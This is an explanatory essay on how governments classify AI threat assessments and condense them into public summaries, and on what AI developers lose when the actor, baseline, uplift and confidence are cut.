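# Classified findings and public summaries in government AI threat assessments

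## What governments assess, what they publish and what developers need from it

A government AI threat assessment is an official judgement about how criminals, terrorists or hostile states could use artificial intelligence to do harm. Officials often draw on secret intelligence, or on technical detail that attackers could use, so the public gets a shorter text and sometimes none at all. AI companies also read the public versions, because they have to decide which dangerous abilities to look for in their models before release.

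The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* runs to a few pages and describes its evidence in one sentence, as research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open sources. The assessors thought it "highly likely" that criminals' use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) would make scams, ransomware and voice cloning more frequent and more sophisticated. They also warned that such systems could help violent groups assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons. To turn these warnings into tests, a developer needs to know which criminals the assessors meant and how skilled they already are, which part of the weapons work is the concern, and whether a model would have to outperform a search engine or a trained chemist before it mattered. The published document doesn't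 show how many of these questions the assessors could answer.

### Who writes assessments, and what the public sees

An intelligence assessment is an analyst's judgement about a threat, drawn from secret and open sources and stated with a degree of likelihood. The analyst weighs many pieces of raw intelligence, such as intercepted messages, together with academic papers, press reports and other relevant material. The UK assessors used "threat" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, defining it as a malicious risk involving an actor with intent, so a chatbot that accidentally gives bad medical advice poses a risk but not a threat.

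Intelligence agencies write some of these assessments and security departments write others. The US Department of Homeland Security, for instance, reported on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Government AI institutes in the UK and the US test models directly, which gives them evidence that an agency watching only attackers would lack. The division of labour is loose. For example, according to RBC-Ukraine's *У Трампа підготують доповідь про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, US Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton confirmed in October 2026 that he would lead a White House group with 120 days to report on the risks of AI. The group will also review the government's existing reports of breaches and of jailbreaks, which are ways users get past a model's safeguards.

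The version of an assessment that a government releases to everyone is its public summary. Readers can meet an assessment in five forms:

- A full report, with the reasoning set out at length. "Full" is relative, since the authors may have cut material without marking the cuts.
- A fact sheet, a page or two of headline findings, such as the one that Homeland Security put out on its CBRN work.
- A report with a classified annex, where the main text is public and a secret attachment goes to officials with permission to read it. Here the reader at least learns that there is more.
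- A statement without sources, in which officials give a conclusion and no grounds for it.
- Nothing.

The fourth form can come from very senior people. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of six cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US warned that frontier models, the most capable ones, would exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They gave no evidence, probability or confidence level for that timeline. They were writing for company boards, and their advice (patch faster, retire unsupported systems, limit who can log in to what) holds whether or not the timeline is right. But the statement gives developers very little help in deciding which attacks to test for.

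The US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the beginning of August 2026, but the framework was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part. The benchmark that the US created in 2026 to identify models with strong cyber capabilities is classified.

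### How developers use threat models

The companies that train frontier models publish policies on severe risks, usually called frontier AI frameworks. Their industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers borrowed threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. A threat model describes in detail how a particular kind of actor could use an AI system to cause a particular harm. Analysts can start with a catastrophe and work back to how a model might contribute, or start with something the model can do and work forward to how it could be misused. The Forum recommends doing both.

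*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) gives more detail on cyber attacks. The developer breaks an attack into the sequence of steps the attacker must complete, known as a kill chain, and states its assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools and resources. It then looks for the bottleneck, the step where attackers of that kind usually get stuck, and designs a test of whether the model gets them past it.

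A threat model needs six elements to do this. The first five condense the Forum's guidance. The sixth comes from intelligence practice and has no heading in the Forum's list of components. The example of a criminal group that emails firms asking them to pay false invoices illustrates all six.

| Element | What the developer needs to know | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who attacks, with what skill, resources and motive | Five people after money, with no programmers and a poor command of their victims' language |
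| Harm | What damage, to whom, on what scale | Small firms lose the price of an invoice |
| Step | The stage of the attack at which AI would help | Writing the emails, but neither finding the addresses nor collecting the money |
| Baseline | What the actor could do without the AI system | Reuse old templates, run them through translation software, hire a writer |
| Uplift | How much more the actor can do with the AI system than with the other tools available | Ten times as many convincing emails a day |
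| Likelihood, with confidence | How probable the misuse is, and how good the evidence for that judgement is | "Likely", with high confidence if police have seized such emails in many cases, and with low confidence if analysts are only reasoning from what the model can write |

Uplift is the element people most often get wrong, and some invented figures show why. Suppose the group can write 100 convincing emails a day by hand, and one recipient in 1,000 pays. In a 30-day month it sends 3,000 emails and collects three payments. With a model that raises its output to 1,000 emails a day, it would collect 30, an uplift of ten. But every payment needs a bank account that nobody can trace to the group. If the group can get only six such accounts a month, it collects six payments, and the uplift is two. If it can get only three, the model adds nothing. A test that counted emails would have shown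 a factor of ten in every case. The police may have good information on how many accounts such a gang can obtain, but an AI company probably has none.

The step and the baseline together determine which test makes sense. For the email group, a developer could run what the Forum calls a controlled trial, or uplift study. Some participants write the emails with the model, others use a search engine and ordinary software, and the researchers compare the results. If the bottleneck were finding software flaws, the developer would instead give the model hacking exercises in an isolated environment. The Forum acknowledges that these exercises have weaknesses. The model receives an explicit target that a real attacker would have to find, practice networks may have no defenders, and the solutions to some puzzles were online when the model was in training.

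### From test results to thresholds

A threshold is the result at which a company has committed to act. Frameworks typically have two in sequence. A model crosses the first, the "enabling capability" threshold, if it shows an ability that could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. The company must then show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough to continue training or release the model. Most companies define the first threshold by what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that, for biological risks, capability tracks risk better than the amount of computing power used in training does, and is easier to measure than risk itself. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes an alternative that starts from intolerable outcomes, sets out threat scenarios that lead to them, and tests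 whether a model could "uniquely enable" one. Because the scenario serves as the threshold, this approach depends even more on the quality of the threat model.

The cyber thresholds that the Forum compiled as of January 2026 treat the fraudulent emails quite differently from company to company. Microsoft has four tiers, and the second, "medium", includes a model that helps a low-skilled actor with phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up money or access) by partly automating the work. Meta lists widespread economic damage from scaled-up fraud and scams as a separate outcome, alongside the automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. The email group would fall far below the thresholds listed for Anthropic and OpenAI, which concern sophisticated or largely automated attacks. The companies are presumably looking at much the same criminals, but they differ in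 how much harm they expect and how much of it they regard as extreme.

Even when developers use similar wording, they may mean different amounts of uplift. Several companies promise to act when a model gives "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that these terms are ambiguous and leave each developer to use its own judgement. It also notes that the frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally give little coverage to highly skilled and well-resourced groups, though these may be able to do the most damage. These groups include state-backed hackers, whom intelligence agencies spend much of their time watching.

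So a government could supply much that developers lack. Developers can draw on public evidence about cyber attacks, including the security firm Mandiant's yearly report on real break-ins and past disasters like the NotPetya malware. For catastrophic harm, however, the Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that developers rely on "limited evidence" about how it would come about and mostly describe risk in words. When they use numbers, these tend to be expert guesses, because there is no history of failures to count as there is in nuclear engineering.

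### Three reasons for a short text

A government might publish only two pages on a subject like this for three reasons. It may be protecting its sources, the people and interception techniques that would be of no further use once exposed. The missing detail may itself be hazardous, because a public account of the step at which amateur weapon makers usually fail would be as useful to the next amateur as to an AI company. Or the assessment may be thin, and the two pages may contain roughly all there is. The UK assessors were open about this last possibility, writing that governments would "highly likely" lack full insight into private-sector progress and that experts had no agreed way to measure and compare models.

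More than one of these explanations can apply to the same document, but they call for different responses from a developer. If the government is protecting sources, a company might learn more by getting staff cleared to read secret material. If it is withholding hazardous detail, that detail could be shared with a small vetted group without involving intelligence sources. If the assessment is thin, the developer gains nothing by asking and is better off doing the research itself. Readers of the public text usually cannot tell which case applies, because a rich assessment and a poor one can look the same in a two-page summary, and few agencies are eager to admit that they know little.

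An episode from December 2026 shows the limits of what an informed reader can learn from public statements. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both intercepts communications and protects the government's own, announced that discoveries by AI companies presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, it issued a joint statement with the White House's cyber director and CISA, the agency that protects the country's computer infrastructure, saying that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Neither statement identified the encryption systems, who had made the discoveries or what effect they had. Reuters reporters could not reconcile the two statements (*US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, The Korea Herald, 2026), and Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presented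 them as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government.

The two statements may be compatible. The NSA was addressing operators of military and intelligence networks, and it pointed out that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A weakness that takes years to exploit is serious for secrets that must last decades but hardly matters to an online shop. On that reading, the statements rest on threat models with different victims and harms, and the agencies published neither model.

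Confidentiality, hazard or modest findings could each explain the missing detail. In the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, a US official declined to name the companies and said only that the warning did not concern the theoretical result on encryption that Anthropic had published that week. That looks like confidentiality. Hazard is just as plausible, since naming a weak algorithm before its users have replaced it invites attacks on them. The findings may also be modest. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some widely used on websites, without claiming that anyone had broken or weakened them. Filippo Valsorda, who writes cryptographic software, told the Journal that such a statement was "not business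 as usual". Joseph Hall, of the company Quantum Secure Encryption, thought the government was stopping well short of a dire warning. Both were judging by the wording, because the agencies had released no findings.

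## Why detail is withheld: protected sources, hazardous content and legal duty

An agency may lawfully withhold part of a threat assessment because it is secret or hazardous, but not because the evidence is thin. Under *Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), which sets the main US classification rules, officials may not classify information to prevent embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or error. An agency that knows very little about AI-assisted poisoning therefore can't keep its report secret for that reason. But if its one good piece of evidence is an intercepted phone call, it can properly withhold the report, and outsiders won't learn how little other evidence the agency had.

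### Sources and methods

Secrecy about sources and methods protects the future supply of information, and sometimes a person's life.

Suppose a gang of five plans to clone a bank director's voice. The leader discusses the plan with two of the others in May, and one of those two is a police informer. If the police publish the sentence "criminals are likely to use voice cloning against banks", the gang learns nothing. If they publish "a gang intends to clone the voice of a regional bank's director", the leader knows that one of his four associates has probably talked. If they add that the plan dates from mid-May, he can narrow his suspects to two. Each detail makes the finding more useful to the bank, and to an AI company that wants to design a test, but it also makes the informer easier to identify. The police can't be sure which detail will give the informer away, because only the leader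 knows whom he told what. So they have reason to cut more than turns out to be necessary.

Disclosure can endanger more than informers. In July 2026, after President Trump said that one official could declassify whatever he wanted, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted a former official on the dangers: "blowing up cyber exploits, putting foreign relationships at risk, or getting people killed". An exploit is a technique for using a flaw in software, and it stops working once the target repairs the flaw. Foreign relationships are at risk because allied services share information in confidence. US rules presume that any unauthorised disclosure of such information causes damage, and US officials must protect it at least as strictly as the government that supplied it requires. An American assessment of AI-enabled crime that relied on British reporting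 would therefore come under British restrictions too.

Governments can often publish what they learned while hiding how they learned it. In January 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico against the United States. Britain wanted to tell the Americans without prompting Germany to change its codes or revealing that it was reading traffic on the Americans' own diplomatic cable. British agents therefore obtained a second copy of the telegram in Mexico City, which made the leak look like the result of a theft there. American newspapers printed the message on 1 March, giving readers its full content but a false idea of its source. The codebreaking gradually became public after the war.

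### Hazardous information

An information hazard is usually defined as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm" (Bostrom, 2011, *Information Hazards*). A chemist's laboratory notes or an AI company's test results can be information hazards even if no spy is involved.

Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can lead to harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a weapon blueprint. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because a capable person who learns that something is possible may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when all the facts are already public. Attackers must search among many ways to do harm, so a government that announces which one worries it most shortens their search.

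An AI threat assessment can create all of these at once. For example, a report might state that untrained people with a chatbot got past a particular stage in making a particular poison. Even if the report contained no recipe, another untrained person would learn from it which poison to choose and which tool to use. The step at which AI helps is therefore probably the most hazardous of a threat model's six elements to publish.

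Bostrom set out only to catalogue the hazards, not to estimate how common or serious they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to withhold it. That depends on what the same fact does for attackers and for defenders. With a software flaw, the agency can tell the manufacturer before the public, and by the time attackers read about the flaw, many of their targets have installed the repair. Biological defences are much slower. A vaccine takes months or years to develop and distribute, while an attacker who lacked only one fact can use it the next day. But if the fact would let public health laboratories recognise a dangerous strain early, and capable attackers could have found it anyway, withholding it mostly hurts the defenders.

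Bostrom points out that withholding an idea can also backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt to conceal it may infer that it is valuable and work harder on it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by the former MI5 officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### The mosaic effect

Officials sometimes withhold details that are harmless on their own because a reader could combine them and expose a source or a hazard. This is called the mosaic effect. In the gang example, one agency might publish the kind of crime, another the month, and a court the town, and the gang's leader could put the three details together.

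Readers can identify a withheld hazard by elimination. For example, if making a weapon takes six stages, a government report might state that AI helps substantially with one of them without naming it. If a university then publishes tests showing no help with four of the stages, and a company's safety report finds none with a fifth, anyone who reads all three documents can infer the remaining stage, though none of them identifies it.

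US law recognises the problem in a limited form. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. Without these two conditions, officials could withhold almost any fact by arguing that someone might combine it with others to learn something sensitive. Such a claim is hard to disprove, because the other facts may be secret too.

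### The law

Executive Order 13526 was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the oversight office wrote that it defines the rules for classification, in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The order has three levels, which depend on the damage that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure: "Confidential" for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. A classifying official needs the authority to classify and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. Four of them bear most directly on AI threats:

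- intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology;
- information from foreign governments;
- the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations and infrastructure;
- the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.

The first two mostly protect sources and the last two mostly protect content, so the law already distinguishes sources from hazards. However, the label on a secret document doesn't tell the public which reason applies. If a document's existence is itself classified, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny it in reply to a freedom of information request.

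The order covers only information that the US government owns, produces, has others produce for it, or controls. If an AI company finds on its own that its model helps with making a biological weapon, the order doesn't cover that finding, even though the hazard is serious. But a government contractor or grantee that produces information it believes needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

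Information about nuclear weapons falls under much stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies as Restricted Data all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Such data are classified as soon as they exist, wherever they originate, without an official having to classify them. Executive Order 13526 does not change these rules.

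The Atomic Energy Act also binds private parties. In 1979, at the government's request, a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, said he had used unclassified material. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher covering similar ground, and no appeals court has decided whether Congress can make a citizen's own deductions secret. An AI company that questions its model in detail about nuclear weapon design could in principle generate Restricted Data, which is a good reason to run such tests with the government.

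The UK also has three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, but the bottom tier covers most of what civil servants write, including routine business, so an OFFICIAL document isn't necessarily public. The tiers are administrative policy, while the criminal penalties come from the Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers damaging disclosures in fields such as intelligence, defence and international relations. Members of the public can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the Act has an absolute exemption for material that MI5, MI6 or GCHQ supplied, so officials don't have to weigh the public interest in releasing it. In the US, by contrast, officials may release properly classified information in exceptional cases if they judge that the public interest outweighs the damage, but this is discretionary and nobody can enforce it in court.

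### What each kind of secrecy lets a government publish

An agency protecting a source can usually publish its conclusion without revealing where the information came from, as Britain and the US did with the Zimmermann telegram. An agency containing a hazard can instead describe the kind and quality of its evidence, such as whether it ran a controlled trial, how many people took part and how confident it is in the result, while leaving out the details an attacker could use.

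| | Protecting a source | Containing a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| What officials can publish | The judgement: "gangs are likely to clone voices" | The evidence behind it: "a trial with 40 novices; moderate confidence" |
| What they need to cut | Who knew, when, where, and how the agency found out | The method, the materials and the point at which attackers get stuck |
| What a threat model loses | Detail on the actor, and the grounds for the likelihood | Detail on the step, the baseline and the uplift |
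| What ends the need | The method falls out of use, or exposure can no longer hurt anyone | Defenders remove the weakness, if they can |
| Who could safely receive the rest | People with clearance and a need to know | Vetted specialists, who may not need to know any secrets about intelligence |

Officials who say they kept a report short because the details are hazardous should still be able to state what kind of study they ran and how good it was. Readers can check for this without seeing the full report. An agency that omits it is either also protecting a source or has no study. Even the subject of a study may be sensitive, because naming it could draw attention to a danger (an attention hazard), but the size of the trial and the confidence in its result rarely are.

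Executive Order 13526 only partly reflects the idea that weapon designs need secrecy for longer than intelligence methods, with a design from 1945 still workable and a phone tap from 1985 no longer in need of protection. Officials must normally set a date for declassification, by default ten years away and at most 25. When historically valuable records reach 25 years, an agency can exempt those whose release would impair an intelligence method still in use, available for use or under development, and those whose release would assist in making weapons of mass destruction. At 50 years both exemptions narrow. Old methods generally lose their protection, but the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction keep it. The next general deadline is 75 years.

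Informers' identities can stay secret about as long as bomb designs. Withholding the names does less harm to readers than it seems, because an agency can publish an informer's information without the name, but can't publish a design concept without its hazardous content. In cyber security, the hazard often fades sooner than the need to protect sources. Once most users have repaired a flaw, an account of it is of little use to attackers, but an agency may still hide how it learned that a foreign service was exploiting the flaw.

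If an informer inside a violent group reports the stage at which its chemists failed, publishing the report would endanger the informer and help other groups avoid the same failure. Removing details that identify the informer would still leave the hazardous technical information, so officials need to decide separately whether to withhold each.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 and 2012, biologists and governments argued publicly over whether to keep research secret because it could be dangerous. Two teams had shown that H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, could be altered to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper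 to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams' work.

The US government referred the papers to its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts on research that others could misuse. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before and could not enforce it. Much of the scientific case for publication rested on surveillance, since laboratories that knew which changes to look for could check whether viruses in poultry were acquiring them. The board responded that specialists could receive the details privately, and the government began work on a system to supply them to people with a legitimate need.

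The system for restricted distribution was never created. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers, health officials and others in Geneva. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay and concluded that nobody could set up restricted distribution in time. Somebody would have had to hold the details, decide who qualified anywhere in the world, and stop recipients from passing them on. The countries where the virus was circulating also had a strong claim to the results, because some of the research had started from their samples. US law was another obstacle. Export controls exempt published research but could apply to withheld details sent to a foreign laboratory, and if the government kept the details, it might have to release them under freedom of information law.

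The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers contained no information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowledge of the mutations could help surveillance. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air did not die from it, which was unclear in his first version. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who dissented, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

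The board's first proposal was a sensible use of hazard-based secrecy, and I think it failed more because of its timing than its principle. By December the press had reported the results around the world, so redaction could protect the data but not the knowledge that such a result was possible. The data also had too many legitimate users, in too many places, for anyone to vet them in a few weeks. A government that wanted to share hazardous findings about AI would find vetting easier, because few companies train frontier models and it knows who they are, but it would need to set up a channel before it had findings to send. The absence of any known misuse since 2012 is weak evidence that publication was safe, because very few people would attempt such an attack anyway.

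### The case against withholding

Withholding detail also does harm. A hospital, bank or AI company can't prepare for an attack that nobody has described to it. Outside reviewers can't correct mistakes in a document they haven't seen, so errors probably last longer in secret assessments than in published ones. Critics add that officials classify far more than they should, which would mean that a document's secrecy is often no evidence that its contents are sensitive.

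Officials largely agree that over-classification is a problem. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a panel at which members of the board, which advises the president and Congress, discussed how chronic over-classification slows the sharing of intelligence. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the deputy head of the Pentagon wrote on 5 October 2026 that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications" and trap vital data. The Air Force, which has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages, had admitted in an August notice to high error rates and frequent over-classification.

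Nobody knows the scale of over-classification. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, notes that the last government-wide figures date from 2017. That year officials reported 58,501 original decisions, which classify information for the first time, and 49 million derivative ones, which reuse or summarise material that is already classified. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) gave figures of 351,150 and about 15.3 million in its *Report to the President 2004*. The number of derivative decisions for each original one rose from about 44 to about 840 between the two reports. This shows how widely a single ruling can be reused, but not how many rulings were wrong, and ISOO stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data were so poor. Aftergood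 (2006) had already complained in *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop* that the annual counts provided no way to assess over-classification.

Inspections give a closer look at a very small sample. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers visits to five agencies, where inspectors read 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. This is not a rate of over-classification, though people sometimes cite such numbers that way. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, and the inspectors gave no figure for documents that should have been public. Their review of nine classification guides, the manuals staff use to decide what to classify, is more informative. Eight fell short in some way, and three either gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision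 to the reader. One agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most of those it counted were email replies and forwards.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that none of this evidence is specific to weapons or AI. A government can classify millions of routine emails unnecessarily and still be right to classify information about a poison. They can also point out that an agency can later publish what it withheld, but it can't take back a dangerous method once it has published it. If a disclosure had one chance in 1,000 of helping someone kill 100,000 people, it would cause 100 expected deaths, and the benefit to defenders would have to be larger than that to justify publication.

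The arithmetic is sound, but officials seldom have either number, and their incentives favour withholding. An official who releases something harmful may lose their career, whereas harm from withholding a report is rarely traced back to that decision. On paper, the rules discourage over-classification. Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information when they have significant doubt about the need to, and it provides for sanctions against those who wilfully over-classify as well as those who leak.

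Later correction is also harder than the reply assumes. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a classified document and can appeal to a government panel if it refuses. The panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. The records that the declassification board wants released include a 7,000-word summary of what presidents read about al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks of September 2001. The 9/11 Commission wanted its records opened, but the summary was still classified in 2026. AI developers need answers about a model within weeks or months of building it, so an assessment released after the default ten years would come too late to help them.

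## How a secret assessment becomes a public summary, and what is lost

Agencies can warn people without waiting for a secret assessment to be declassified by circulating a second version that leaves out whatever would expose a source or help an attacker. Several people work on this rewriting, known as sanitisation, and nearly all of them have a reason to make the text vaguer. Much of what they cut makes no difference to most readers, but some of it would have changed those readers' conclusions.

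### From draft to release

The US has published many of its rules for writing these assessments. They come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate what the intelligence shows from what they assume, consider other explanations, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the purpose of describing sources is to let readers judge the quality and quantity of the evidence for themselves.

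Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from analytic confidence, which is their rating of the evidence behind a judgement. ODNI assigns a probability range to each likelihood term, so "likely" means 55 to 80%. Confidence depends on the number and quality of the sources, the reasoning, and how well the analysts understand the subject.

Suppose two analysts both think there is a 70% chance that a gang will clone voices next year. One has read the gang's messages for months, and the other has heard one rumour. Both should write "likely", but the first has high confidence and the second has low. One new report could move the second analyst from 70% to 20% but would barely move the first. The US rules forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. The rule is sensible, but an editor who keeps only the headline sentence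 always loses the confidence level.

The writers then mark which portions of the text are classified and at what level, as Executive Order 13526 requires. In practice they usually mark every paragraph. Under ODNI's *ICD 710*, whoever originates information decides its marking and must choose the lowest appropriate level. A document takes the level of its most highly classified paragraph, so one Top Secret paragraph among forty makes the whole document Top Secret, even if most of the others could be published.

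Next, the agencies that own the sources review the text. Much intelligence is marked "originator controlled", which means that the agency that supplied it decides who else may see it. An assessment that draws on five agencies' reports may need five permissions, and any of the five can ask for vaguer wording. Each agency checks for damage to its own sources, but it may be nobody's job to check whether the remaining text still gives a fair account of the whole assessment.

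US agencies have a standard form for removing or generalising what the reviewers object to. It is called a tearline, and it gives the substance of a secret report without identifying sources, methods or operations. The name comes from paper reports, whose recipients could tear off the lower part and pass it on. ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires the facts and judgements in a tearline to be consistent with the original. It allows producers to leave out eight categories of information, including covert action, details that identify a source, and foreign governments' information that those governments have restricted.

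None of the eight categories obviously covers an analyst's confidence, another agency's dissent, or an estimate of what attackers could do without AI. The directive gives officials little support for cutting these things, but it doesn't clearly require officials to keep them either. It does require agencies to issue unevaluated reports of threats to particular people, places or targets in the US with an unclassified tearline that labels the source's credibility as "undetermined" or "potentially credible".

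A recipient can request a tearline, suggest wording and say who will use it. The agency generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and must give reasons if it refuses. The requester can appeal to the head of that agency, and agency heads can take a dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. An AI company that has never seen the original report would need an official to use this procedure on its behalf.

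Threat reports under originator control must normally come with a tearline, a version that can be shared more widely, but ODNI exempts National Intelligence Estimates, the president's daily briefs and finished assessments that draw on all sources. A broad assessment of AI threats would almost certainly fall into the last group. So until someone asks, agencies don't have to write a shareable version of the documents most likely to weigh the evidence and record disagreements.

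A tearline may still be classified, but at a lower level or with fewer restrictions. Publishing it requires further clearance, and press officers, lawyers and other departments may edit it for length, tone and policy as well as secrecy. The British process is much the same. Under the "action-on" rule, anyone who receives intelligence from a British agency needs its permission before using it in a way that could reveal it. British assessors also have their own scale for words such as "likely", called the probability yardstick.

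### An invented example

Everything in this example is invented. A British agency has written a secret paragraph about a criminal group that it calls Heron:

> Between March and August, Heron used the model Quill to write deceptive emails in 3 of the 11 intrusions we attribute to it. Our sources are an intercepted chat and a laptop that police seized. Heron is highly likely to use Quill again within a year. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because the laptop covers only two months. The cyber agency doubts that Quill mattered, since Heron got into the other eight firms with emails it wrote itself.

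The foreign service that intercepted the chat objects to naming the group and the model, because only four people knew which model Heron preferred. The police object to the dates, because the laptop's owner is awaiting trial. Without the group and the period, "3 of the 11" has no meaning, so the editor writes "some intrusions". The editor also cuts the sentence on sources, the sentence on confidence because it depends on the laptop, and the dissent because it mentions the eight firms. Finally, a press officer who finds "intrusions" too technical merges the paragraph into a public bulletin on fraud, which says, "Criminals are highly likely to use generative AI in fraud."

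| What vanished | Secret paragraph | Public sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One group, Heron | "Criminals" |
| Tool | Quill | "Generative AI" |
| Count | 3 of 11 intrusions | Nothing |
| Period | March to August | Nothing |
| Sources | Two, an intercept and a laptop | Nothing |
| Confidence | Moderate, with the reason | Nothing |
| Dissent | The cyber agency doubts that the model mattered | Nothing |
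| Baseline | Eight intrusions without the model | Nothing |

Every edit was defensible, and the public sentence is true. It also passes the American test of consistency with the original. Heron are criminals, so if they are highly likely to use a model again, it is at least as likely that some criminals will. Any vague claim that follows from a precise one will pass this test.

But many readers will take the sentence to mean that most fraud now involves AI, and the secret evidence doesn't support that. Heron used the model in 3 of its 11 known intrusions (27%). Even if those 11 were a random sample of the group's work, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 61%. They include only intrusions that succeeded and that the agency discovered, so they aren't a random sample, and nobody can tell whether the emails written with Quill worked better than the others.

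The count was also the only information about the baseline. A developer who read the secret paragraph would notice that Heron had broken into eight firms without help, and would probably conclude that the model saved the group a little work. With only the public sentence, a developer might reasonably make email fraud one of its top testing priorities.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

The best documented comparison between a secret assessment and its public version concerns Iraq. In October 2002, the US agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of the whole intelligence community, on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A few days later the CIA published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), a public white paper of fewer than 30 pages, and that month Congress voted to authorise war. The Senate intelligence committee compared the two texts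 and published its findings in July 2004. The comparison below draws on those findings and on the parts of the estimate that the White House released in July 2003, which are reprinted in the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*.

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" the four |
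| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | The head of Air Force intelligence disagrees that they are mainly for chemical or biological attack | "Most analysts" believe they are probably for biological attack |
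| Biological attack | Iraq could deliver agents by missile, aircraft or covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" |
| Confidence | A list of judgements under high, moderate and low | No such list |

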